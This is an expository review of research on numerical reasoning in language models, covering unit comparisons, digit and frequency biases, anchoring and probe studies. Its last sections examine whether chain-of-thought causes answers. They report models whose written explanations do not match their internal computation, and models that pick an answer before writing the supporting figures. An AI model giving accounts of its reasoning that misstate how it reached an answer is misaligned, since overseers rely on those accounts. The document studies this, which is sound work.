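For 110 cm against 1.2 m, the numerals contribute log 110 − log 1.2 = 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96. A centimetre is a hundredth of a metre, so the units contribute −2. The margin is negative, about −0.04, so 1.2 m is longer. The numeral cue favours 110 cm, but the unit cue favours 1.2 m by slightly more.

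All the models were accurate when the margin was large in either direction and much less accurate near zero, where the two cues nearly cancelled. A conflict between the cues was not enough to cause errors. The cues conflict for 5,000 cm against 2 m, but the margin is 1.4, and the models generally found comparisons like this easy.

To find out what drives the models' preferences, Sasaki and colleagues built surrogate models, linear formulas that predict how strongly a language model prefers one answer to the other. They scored each formula by R², the share of the variation in preference that it explains on new examples. A formula that scores 0 does no better than always predicting the average, and one with a negative score does worse. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Near the boundary" means a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger length is at most 1.6 times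 the smaller.

| Inputs of the surrogate | R², all comparisons | R², near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the numeral and unit cues | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Thresholds on the two cues | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Exact sizes of the two cues | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

Sasaki and colleagues take this as evidence that the model combines coarse cues, much like the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described for sums. Near the boundary, the signs of the two cues explain 76% of the variation, while the true margin explains only 2%. Much of this contrast comes from using signs instead of sizes, since the exact sizes of the same cues also explain very little.

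Even a perfect solver would get a low score in the last row. Suppose a solver always prefers the right answer with the same confidence and is tested on margins spread evenly from −6 to 6. The best straight line through its preferences passes through zero and rises slowly, so it predicts almost no preference near the boundary. The line's R² there would be about 0.05, although the solver makes no errors. A fair comparison would test the signs of the cues against the sign of the true margin, which none of the 34 surrogates uses.

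The score of 0.763 is also hard to interpret because a comparison can use two different units or the same unit twice. Metric length units differ by a factor of at least 10, so when two different units are compared near the boundary, the larger numeral always goes with the smaller unit. The signs then show which side has the larger unit but very little about which length is greater. If they predict the model's preference, the model must be biased towards larger units or larger numerals, which would be a shortcut. When the units are the same, as in 1.1 m against 1.2 m, the sign of the numeral cue gives the right answer, so predicting the model's preference from it does not reveal an error.

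These same-unit comparisons may account for much of the score. In the four settings with four units each, the signs explained 64% to 76% of the variation near the boundary. In the setting that mixed metric and imperial lengths, which has eight units and so probably fewer same-unit pairs, R² was −0.060. That low value could also arise because the sign of the unit cue doesn't reflect the size of the difference, and a metre is only 9% longer than a yard. Reporting same-unit comparisons separately would show how much they contribute to the score.

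### Swapping the cues inside the model

Sasaki and colleagues then used Distributed Alignment Search to look for parts of the hidden state that carry the two cues. Each test combined three questions, as in this invented case:

1. The base question is "2 cm or 7 m", and the right answer is 7 m.
2. The numeral cue comes from "300 m or 3 km", where it is log 300 − log 3 = 2.
3. The unit cue comes from "5 m or 8 cm", where it is also 2.
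4. The sum of the new cues is 4, so after the patch the model should choose the first option, 2 cm.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the patched model gave the expected answer in 87.6% to 95.5% of held-out cases, depending on the layer and the random seed, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit. Patching the two lengths on a common scale, or the four numerals and units separately, also did better than chance but was less effective. The ranking was the same in the other models.

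High accuracy with a learned map does not prove that these cues produce the model's ordinary answers. The comparison with other sets of variables helps, but Sasaki and colleagues did not try an absurd target like the ones that exposed Sutter and colleagues' false carry.

Even if the cues are real, the experiment does not show that the model uses them crudely. The expected answer in every test was the sign of the sum of the numeral cue and the unit cue, which is the true margin. A solver that adds the two cues exactly will therefore always be right, even if it never converts centimetres to metres. Taken at face value, the interventions show a model following the correct rule in a different order.

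### Could a noisy conversion look the same?

Suppose instead that a model converts both lengths to a common scale, but imprecisely. It will easily compare a kilometre with a centimetre but will often fail on 110 cm against 1.2 m, so its accuracy will also fall near the boundary. The noise here is imprecision in the hidden states. Random sampling adds none, because the models always gave their most probable answer.

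Two papers provide independent evidence of such imprecision. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that hidden states represent numbers mainly on a compressed, logarithmic scale, where the ratio of two numbers matters more than their difference. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to read the size of numbers from the hidden states of several small open models. The probes' typical error was about 2.3% on simple artificial text and 19% on scientific papers.

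We can roughly estimate how these errors affect comparisons by treating the figures as medians and assuming that the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale and independent for the two lengths. With a typical error of 2.3%, a solver would compare 110 cm and 1.2 m correctly about 97% of the time. With a 19% error, it would be right only 59% of the time, but it would still almost never confuse lengths that differ by a factor of 10. The probes read plain numbers rather than lengths with units, so the calculation shows only that a plausible amount of noise could produce the drop.

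Noise alone cannot explain everything, though, because it would cause errors in both directions and leave little for the cues to predict when the units differ. For mixed metric and imperial lengths, where the signs of the cues failed, a much broader set of cues that included the identity of the units still explained 64% of the variation near the boundary. The model apparently leans towards one side for particular units. A biased conversion would also produce this lean. For example, a model that treated a metre as 150 cm would convert 1.2 m to 180 cm and wrongly choose it over anything from 121 to 179 cm.

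A simple experiment could narrow this down by keeping one length at 1.2 m and raising the other from 60 to 240 cm in small steps. If the model's conversion is unbiased but noisy, its preference should switch near 120 cm, with errors on both sides. If the conversion is biased, the switch should happen elsewhere, for example at 180 cm. A model that used only the signs of the cues would not switch at all, because the larger numeral and the larger unit stay on the same sides. Sasaki and colleagues' finding that accuracy recovers away from the boundary counts against this last possibility, though they state that their methods do not uniquely identify the model's mechanism.

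Comparisons can also fail for reasons other than imprecise conversion. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. After a model had processed both numbers, a probe could identify the larger one from the model's hidden state with over 90% accuracy, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. The models evidently often failed to use the information the probe found.

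Written reasoning can make the conversion explicit. In an example from Sasaki and colleagues, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, a margin of only −0.004. It converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second.

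## Answers pulled towards frequent, associated or nearby numbers

A comparison has only two possible answers, so a wrong one reveals little about its cause. When a model has to produce a number, the direction of its error can suggest the cause. The answer may move towards a number that is common in text, a number associated with the same person or place, or another number in the prompt. Not every such pull is a shortcut, because a common or nearby number is sometimes a reasonable guess.

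### Frequent numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, compared a model's accuracy at arithmetic with how often the numbers appear in its training data. This was possible because the research group EleutherAI had published both its GPT models and the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection used to train them. The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile. They then asked GPT-J to add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first up to 100 and the second up to 50. Their measure was the model's accuracy when the first number was among the most common tenth, minus its accuracy when the first number was among the rarest tenth.

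With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved 35.9% of the multiplications, with a gap of 77.6 points, and 88.2% of the additions, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well on common and rare numbers. But people who can multiply still find 10 × 37 easier than 87 × 37. The most common numbers up to 100 are probably mostly small or round, and those are also the easiest to multiply by, so size and roundness are confounders. The study is observational. The researchers did not vary a number's frequency while holding its difficulty fixed, and they say they make no causal claim.

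Their results offer some support for each explanation. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by the rarer 23, and the size of the numbers can hardly explain that. The conversions between units of time suggest that difficulty matters too. Turning decades into years only requires adding a zero, and with eight examples GPT-J got 99.6% right, with no gap between common and rare quantities. Turning years into months requires multiplying by 12, and GPT-J got 45.4% right, with a gap of 55 points.

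A fairer test would compare operands of equal difficulty. An even better one would control how often chosen numbers appear in the training text, as Chan and colleagues did with country names. Even a real effect of frequency would not necessarily be a shortcut, since a model might have memorised more products of common numbers, as children memorise times tables.

### A preference for the digit 1

A gap in accuracy doesn't show where the wrong answers land. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked at the digits that models write. Benford's law describes the first digits of many collections of real-world numbers:

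P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

By this formula, 30.1% of the numbers start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. The researchers found about the same pattern in the OLMo 2 models' training text and asked whether it leads models to write too many small digits.

In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to identify the last number in a list and then double it. Given a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, it gave 1.81 as the last number. It was much more accurate for low digits (1 and 2) than for high ones (8 and 9). Hard calculation cannot be the reason, because the task involves almost no arithmetic.

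The main test used over 1,000 problems of each of seven kinds, balanced so that every digit appeared equally often in the correct answers. All six models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, compared with 10% in the correct answers. The skew was stronger among the first wrong digits in its incorrect answers, where the distribution came close to Benford's law.

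Shao and colleagues take the skew in the wrong digits as evidence that the preference causes errors, but the skew could have another cause. The benchmark balances the digits of the right answers but not those of the wrong ones. Products and quotients tend to follow Benford's law, so a model that makes a mistake in one step and calculates the rest correctly will often get a number that starts with 1, whether or not it prefers that digit.

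They therefore also intervened by scoring each feed-forward neuron on how strongly its output favoured the digit 1 over other tokens, then switching off the top 0.01% whenever the model was writing a digit. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, the model in which this corrected the most answers. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Task | Share of 1s (%) | Wrong answers corrected (% of all) | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers spoiled (% of all) |
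|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a function | 16.45 → 14.93 | 3.49 | +1.22 | 2.27 |
| Solve a linear equation | 15.85 → 14.13 | 5.05 | +0.68 | 4.37 |
| Nearest whole root | 16.25 → 13.46 | 4.96 | −0.80 | 5.76 |
| Next term of a sequence | 14.06 → 12.43 | 4.73 | +1.34 | 3.39 |

Turning the neurons off spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected. In one corrected answer, a model had correctly reached 366k = 5856 but then gave k as 161, and with the neurons off it answered 16. Over all 16 combinations of model and task, accuracy rose by an average of 0.16 points according to the paper's main results and by 0.01 according to its appendix, which gives different figures for the same experiment. In Mistral 7B, the intervention cut the share of 1s in the root problems from 21.64% to 10.70%, but accuracy still fell slightly from its starting point of 0.93%.

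So these neurons help to produce 1s, including some wrong ones, but it is much less clear that the neurons are an important source of errors. The researchers report no comparison with random neurons, so some of the corrections may come simply from disturbing the model, as with the random attention heads in Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment also doesn't show that the training text caused the preference. Shao and colleagues say that showing this would require interventions during training.

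### Reading one attribute from another

Numbers can also be associated because they describe the same person or place. People born later usually die later, and countries with more land tend to have more inhabitants. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues asked whether models keep such attributes separate. They studied Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 32 billion).

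They trained probes using partial least squares. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 values, but there were only 1,000 people or places to learn each attribute from. An ordinary regression, with a separate weight for every value, could fit so few examples perfectly by chance. Partial least squares instead finds a weighted sum of the values that varies as strongly as possible with an attribute such as birth year. It then finds another sum that captures some of what the first missed, and so on, and predicts the year from a small number of these sums.

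Takagi and colleagues applied each probe to questions about other attributes, using 402 people and 777 places. The probe for the year someone started working predicted birth years more accurately than the birth-year probe did. Some probes also predicted another attribute better than expected from the real correlation between the two attributes. They conclude that the models amplify real-world correlations.

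This may partly reflect how the probes were tested. When a model reads "In what year was Karl Popper born?", its hidden state may already contain the year it is about to answer. A probe trained on one question about years could learn to read that answer, and would then work on any other question about years. But the overlap does not come only from the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation across attributes fell only from 0.251 to 0.206 when the prompt contained just a name. A more direct test of amplification would be to ask a model for many populations and areas and check whether its answers correlate more strongly than the true figures do.

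To separate two related attributes, the researchers used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities go together when a third is held constant. For a probe's prediction P, the birth year B and the death year D, the formula is

r(P, B | D) = [r(P, B) − r(P, D) × r(B, D)] / √[(1 − r(P, D)²) × (1 − r(B, D)²)]

Suppose the prediction correlates at 0.8 with birth year and 0.7 with death year, and the two years correlate at 0.9. Then

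r(P, B | D) = (0.8 − 0.7 × 0.9) / √(0.51 × 0.19) = 0.17 / 0.311 = 0.55

The prediction still correlates with birth year after controlling for death year. Its correlation with death year after controlling for birth year is only −0.02 / 0.262 = −0.08, so the original correlation of 0.7 with death year came almost entirely from birth year.

The actual results were lopsided. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

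| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Own attribute, other held constant | Other attribute, own held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The probe for when a person started work mostly tracked birth year, and the probe for area also captured a good deal of information about population. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store common facts more firmly than rare ones, so their representation of a less familiar attribute draws partly on a more familiar one.

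The result for people is fragile, however, because birth year and start of work correlate at 0.98. If a prediction correlates at 0.90 with one and 0.88 with the other, its partial correlation with the first is 0.40. If both correlations were 0.89, it would be 0.20. Differences like those in the table can therefore come from very small differences in a probe's predictions. The evidence for population and area is more robust because they correlate at only about 0.57.

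Borrowing from a related number can also be sensible. If a model doesn't know when someone started working, its best option is to estimate the date from their year of birth. The pull becomes an error when the model has the right figure available but gives a worse one. This experiment can't establish how often that happens, because probes can show that a figure is present in the model but not whether the model uses it.

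### Editing one attribute

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already intervened on such representations. They used partial least squares to find directions in Llama 2's hidden states that correlate with an attribute. They then shifted the hidden states at token positions around a person's or place's name by varying amounts along one of these directions and recorded the model's answers.

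Shifting Llama 2 13B's activations along a direction for birth year changed its answer for Karl Popper from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Shifting them along a direction for population raised its answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 inhabitants to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The last two figures are familiar as the populations of China and the world, and Heinzerling and Inui suspect that such jumps occur partly because these numbers are frequent in the training data.

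The edits also changed answers about attributes they did not target. The researchers measured each effect by the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the number in the answer. When they edited the 13-billion-parameter model along a birth-year direction, the correlation was 0.84 for the stated birth year and 0.68 for the stated death year. Averaged over all attributes, it was 0.85 for the intended attribute and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53, so the edits were hardly specific to the intended attribute.

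Some of these side effects are correct. If Popper had been born in 1968, he would not have died in 1994, so it is consistent for a model to move both dates. But the average also includes pairs with almost no real connection, such as elevation and latitude, and this reasoning doesn't justify those side effects. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a general direction for "large" and "small" that it converts into years, metres or inhabitants as the question requires.

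Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. If an edit moved the birth year by 60 years and the death year by two, both could get the same score, as long as each moved steadily in one direction. The experiment therefore shows that the attributes share some of their causal mechanisms, but it does not measure how much an error in one would distort another.

### Example answers in the prompt

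Takagi and colleagues also tested how other numbers in the prompt affect an answer, by putting solved examples before the real question. In one prompt, the examples give the areas of four towns, including Anaheim and Gdynia, all between 120 and 135 square kilometres. The model then has to give the area of Sapporo, which is about 1,121 square kilometres.

The researchers asked 1,000 questions about each of six attributes and calculated the partial correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example answers, holding the true answer constant. The correlation was positive in all four models, rose with the number of examples, and was higher in the smaller model of each family. Changing the order of the examples or the layout of the prompt made no systematic difference. Spreading the example values over a wider range weakened the effect slightly.

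The same pull appeared in the models' hidden states. With eight examples in the prompt, the researchers applied their probes to the hidden state at the final question mark. The probed value correlated with the average of the examples, most strongly in the middle layers of the Llama models. It correlated less strongly with the model's answer, and the difference between the two correlations grew with model size. Larger models thus seem to represent the examples internally, but the examples seem to affect their answers less. The researchers did not patch these states, so the examples may influence the answer by another route.

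### When following the examples makes sense

Examples carry real information. They can show that the answer should be in square kilometres instead of square miles, or that the questions are about small towns. A solver who is unsure of a fact should also give some weight to the typical value. In the simplest statistical model,

estimate = w × recalled value + (1 − w) × average of examples

w = s² / (s² + e²)

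where s is the spread of true values around the average and e is the typical error of the solver's memory. Suppose someone recalls a birth year as 1900, with a typical error of 10 years, and the examples suggest a group of people born around 1840, give or take 30 years. Then w is 900/1,000 = 0.9, and the best estimate is 1894. If the typical error is only 2 years, w is 0.996 and the estimate stays at 1900.

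A sensible solver would therefore be pulled less when it knows more, and more when it is given more examples, because they give a better estimate of the typical value. Takagi and colleagues found both patterns, so neither is evidence of a flaw. A model makes an error if it confidently gives the right area of Sapporo when asked directly but a wrong one after reading about Anaheim. Testing only questions that the model answers correctly and confidently when asked directly would show how often this happens.

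Another approach uses a number that cannot be informative. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, began each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or a high number. Psychologists call the pull of such a number anchoring. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same token length replaced the number. The models then chose among nine answers to a factual question, with the answers listed in many different orders.

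The irrelevant number shifted the average answer towards itself in all four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen, where low numbers lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of options and high numbers raised it by 20%. For a question with options from 15 to 49 days, those shifts would be about 5 and 7 days. In the base version of Llama, the shifts were about 4% in either direction, or little more than a day on the same question.

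A sensible estimator would ignore the slot machine's number, so this is an error. But the number was also one of the nine options, so the model may favour an option it has just seen, which would shift its average in the same way as a pull towards nearby values. Removing that option would show whether the model also chooses nearby options more often.

Owusu and colleagues then ran the control prompt again, replacing most internal values with those from the prompt with the number and keeping the control values only in the pathways that seemed to matter most for the choice between the correct option and the slot machine's number. Keeping even a small set of these pathways preserved most of the control run's preference for the correct option, and largely the same pathways mattered for low and high numbers. They also cite earlier experiments in which models with low confidence remained susceptible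 to anchoring even when they were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that letting models reason reduced anchoring more than other remedies but did not eliminate it.

### Numbers read as text

Numbers can also be close as text, as 685 and 785 are, because they differ by a single digit. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models confuse this kind of closeness with closeness in value. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999.

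They then predicted the ratings from two distances. Edit distance is the number of characters one must change, insert or delete to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart. Numerical distance depends on the ratio of the two numbers. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explains, averaged over the models. In two versions of the prompt, the researchers wrapped the numbers in the programming labels "int" for whole numbers or "str" for text.

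| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Added by edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Whole numbers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Text | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much a model reads numbers as text. Numbers that are close in value, such as 331 and 332, often share digits, so edit distance would partly explain a judge's ratings even if the judge considered only value. By this measure, the influence of text shrinks but does not disappear when the prompt labels the numbers as whole numbers.

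None of this is an error, since someone asked only how similar 100 and 200 are could reasonably mention the zeros. Marjieh and colleagues therefore added a task with a right answer. In it, a chemist needs a concentration of about 785 parts per million and can choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. GPT-4o chose the wrong tube in 0.02% of such cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 11.38% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36.86%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates were 0.41%, 19.04% and 47.03%.

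Shared digits are a plausible cause but not the only one. A model that could not compare the concentrations and guessed would be wrong half the time, which is close to the smallest model's error rate for five digits. The test lacks a control in which the wrong tube is about as far from 785 but shares no digit with it in the same place, such as 676. If errors were much rarer with that tube, the shared digits would be the cause.

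### 9.11 and 9.8

The best-known error of this kind is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or 9.8. In software versions and numbered sections, 9.11 comes after 9.8, so a model might be applying a rule from such texts to decimals. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, looked for the cause inside the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The model was wrong in all 1,000 trials when the prompt marked the question and answer with the letters Q and A, and right in all 1,000 when the prompt had a plainer layout ending in "Answer:".

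Replacing the output of the attention heads in layer 10 with their output from the plain layout corrected the error. The reverse replacement made the model answer wrongly in the plain layout. Replacing attention output did not work in any other layer, and replacing a layer's whole state produced gibberish. This is causal evidence that the attention output of layer 10 carries information that determines the answer to this question.

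Sandoval's result is weak evidence about decimals in general. The model always took its most probable token, so 1,000 trials of one prompt amount to little more than a single trial. Sandoval tried only five pairs of decimals. The error appeared in two of them, and the repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11. The paper is also inconsistent about which heads are necessary, giving all 32 in one place and any eight of the even-numbered ones in another.

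A model that treated the digits after the point as a whole number would also put 8.12 above 8.7 and 3.25 above 3.4, but Llama ordered both pairs correctly in both layouts. Its error therefore doesn't fit a general confusion between decimals and version numbers, and the cause may be something particular to 9.11, such as its use as a date.

These experiments cover one small model from 2024, so they don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still make the error. GPT-4o's results with the test tubes suggest that confusion between text and quantity was already rare in stronger models, at least for whole numbers. A useful test of newer models would cover hundreds of pairs of decimals in several layouts, including pairs like 9.11 and 9.08, where reading the numbers as version numbers also gives the right answer.

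## Whether written reasoning causes the answer

When a model writes out a derivation and then gives a number, the number may not have come from the derivation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written explanation of how it reached 95 included carrying a 1, but its internal trace showed no such step. Some models comparing two quantities seemed to choose first and write the figures afterwards. Researchers can test whether the number depends on the derivation by changing the derivation and checking whether the number changes too.

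### Instruction, reasoning and answer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used a causal graph with three nodes: the instruction (Z), the chain of thought (X) and the final answer (Y). The instruction is the framing of the task, such as "act as a math teacher", solved examples and stray remarks. The problem stays the same throughout each experiment.

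```
Wanted route:      Z → X → Y
Unwanted route:    Z → Y
```

Ideally, the instruction prompts the reasoning, and the reasoning alone settles the answer. An arrow from Z to Y means that a cue in the prompt can change the answer while bypassing the reasoning. Bao and colleagues tested both arrows into Y, which gives four possible structures:

| Structure | X affects Y | Z affects Y directly | Their interpretation |
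|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | yes | no | The model reasons |
| Common cause | no | yes | The model explains an answer it already favours |
| Full connection | yes | yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | no | no | The answer comes from the question alone, or at random |

Researchers tested whether the written reasoning causes the answer by keeping the instruction and replacing the reasoning. They used either a correct derivation or the model's own reasoning with its numbers changed to random digits. If the model uses the reasoning, the correct derivation should raise accuracy and the random digits should lower it.

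To test whether the instruction directly affects the answer, the researchers changed the instruction but kept the reasoning the same. In one version, GPT-4 rephrased the instruction for another role, such as a chef or a detective. In another, the researchers added "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong number.

The average treatment effect is the accuracy after the change minus the accuracy before it. McNemar's test then checks whether the effect could be chance, using only the problems whose outcome flipped. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right,

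χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With b = 20 and c = 5, the statistic is 225/25 = 9, which gives p = 0.003, below the 0.01 threshold that Bao and colleagues set. With b = c = 20, the statistic is 0, even though 40 answers changed. The test therefore detects only a net change in accuracy. It also misses cases where a wrong answer changes to a different wrong answer.

### One false product

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 24 pens and sells 15 pens. The model writes 3 × 24 = 72, then 72 − 15 = 57. An experimenter changes the first line to 3 × 24 = 82, deletes the rest and lets the model continue. Four things can happen:

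- The model answers 67. It subtracted 15 from the false 82, so the written number caused the answer and also made it wrong.
- It writes that 3 × 24 is really 72 and answers 57. It noticed the error, and its corrected reasoning may well have caused the answer.
- It answers 57 without comment. The false line did not determine the answer, but the model may have recomputed the product internally, remembered the problem or followed a cue in the prompt.
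- It answers something else, such as 62. The change disrupted the calculation, and the answer says little about where the number came from.

An accuracy score treats both routes to 57 as evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of the models that Bao and colleagues tested. "Add" means adding six-digit numbers, and "multiply" means multiplying three-digit numbers.

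| Model and task | No reasoning | Own reasoning | Correct reasoning | Corrupted reasoning | Own reasoning, wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, add | 96.2 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, multiply | 54.2 | 45.4 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 30.0 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4, add | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4, multiply | 48.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 4.0 | 84.8 |
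| GPT-4, GSM8K | 49.6 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 94.6 |

On GSM8K word problems, GPT-3.5 followed whatever reasoning it was given and ignored the suggested answer. On addition problems, by contrast, it hardly needed written steps, and in 64.8% of them it wrote faulty steps but still gave the right total.

When Llama 2 7B and 70B and three logic tasks are included, only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task were causal chains, while 10 were full connections. These models are now obsolete, but the results show a problem with the method. Corrupting GPT-4's reasoning on GSM8K lowered its score by 1.6 points, while leaving the reasoning out lowered it by about 45. The written steps evidently helped, and GPT-4 probably corrected the false digits by using the question. Some of the benefit could also come from the computation that extra tokens allow, whatever they contain. *Chain-of-Thought Is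 Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which meaningless filler tokens improved performance, particularly after models were trained to use them.

Bao and colleagues also count correct steps followed by a wrong answer as an inconsistency. This happened in 44.0% of GPT-3.5's multiplications, and it can be a simple arithmetic error. In one example, GPT-4 correctly reached 3,432 + 17,160 + 514,800 but gave the sum as 533,392 instead of 535,392.

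### Ordinary and reasoning-trained models

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the analysis to reasoning models, which produce a long passage of thinking before a shorter written solution. They added the thinking as a fourth node, T. They dropped the test with correct reasoning, using only corrupted text and suggested wrong answers.

Reasoning models differ in their training. Distillation trains a model to imitate the written solutions of a stronger one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model attempt problems and reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer. Fu and colleagues tested each model on six tasks: addition, multiplication, three logic tasks, and either GSM8K or the harder MATH500 problems.

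| Model | Main training method | Causal chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ordinary | 0 of 6 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B | ordinary | 2 of 6 each |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | ordinary | 3 of 6 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B, Qwen 32B and Llama 8B | distillation | 3 of 6 each |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | both | 5 of 6 |

The average is 30% for the ordinary models and 63% for the reasoning models, but this partly compares old models with new ones. The three 32-billion-parameter models share a base, so comparing them is fairer. Distillation left the count at 3, while QwQ-32B reached 5. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning explains the difference.

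However, the counts depend heavily on which effects are statistically significant. Addition did not count as a sixth causal chain for DeepSeek-R1 because a suggested wrong answer significantly lowered its accuracy, from 99.6% to 97.8%. A suggested wrong answer lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 2.5 points on a logic task with only 204 problems, but that drop was not significant, so the task counted as a chain. The label is also a poor indicator of how strongly the written reasoning affects the answer. DeepSeek-R1's MATH500 result counts as a chain, although corrupting its written solutions lowered accuracy only from 96.2% to 85.8%.

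Dropping the test with correct reasoning also changed GPT-4's classification on GSM8K from causal chain to isolation, although the accuracy figures were the same. Fu and colleagues interpret isolation as memorising, but a model that had memorised the answers should not fail half the problems when it has to answer immediately.

Corrupting DeepSeek-R1's thinking had almost no effect on its answers when the written solution was kept. The thinking could still be useful, because the solution already contained its results and the experiment measured only the direct effect of the thinking (T) on the answer (Y).

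### Reinforcement learning and irrelevant numbers

To study training more closely, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on math problems with reinforcement learning. The number of tasks classified as causal chains rose from 1 to 4, but the reasoning did not gain influence over the answer. On average, corrupting the reasoning removed 61.2% of the model's accuracy before training and 58.7% after. The average effect of suggesting a wrong answer fell from 7.5% to 5.5%, though on addition problems it rose from 7.2% to 20.4%. One logic task was newly classified as a causal chain because the effect of the suggestion fell from 3.1% to 1.9% and was no longer significant.

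They also measured reliance on irrelevant numbers with Math500-Noop, a version of MATH500 in which GPT-4.1-mini added one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem. One problem defines a function f and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0), and the new version adds "given that a = 7 and b = −5". The measure is the relative loss of accuracy:

Δ = (accuracy on Math500 − accuracy on Math500-Noop) / accuracy on Math500

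A fall from 60% to 45% gives a Δ of 0.25, or 25%. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, Δ fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained the base version of this model on the same set of problems using either distillation or reinforcement learning. Distillation gave the higher score on the original questions, while reinforcement learning gave the higher score when the questions included the irrelevant numbers.

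This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made these small models less easily distracted. However, the test has no filler clauses of equal length like those of Qu and Gomes, so it cannot separate the effect of an irrelevant number from that of a longer question. The connection with the causal graph is also uncertain. Across training checkpoints, the change in Δ correlated at −0.68 with the change in the number of causal chains (p = 0.065). That p-value implies eight data points. Two must be the starting checkpoints, where both changes are zero by definition, and the other six come from two training runs.

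Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning can reduce how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model already was to give its eventual answer. If that probability is about the same from the first token on, the reasoning has little causal importance. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B on 40 tasks, causal importance fell on 19. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where causal importance ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

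The reward depends on the final answer, so it does not specifically reinforce using the written steps when a model can reach the answer without them. This may explain why the two groups of researchers, who tested different tasks, disagree about reinforcement learning.

### When a model ignores an inserted error

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) inserted false numbers into correct word-problem solutions written by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They read the resulting solutions to separate corrections stated in the text from silent ones. All three models recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more stated corrections and fewer silent ones, while the other two models mainly made more silent ones.

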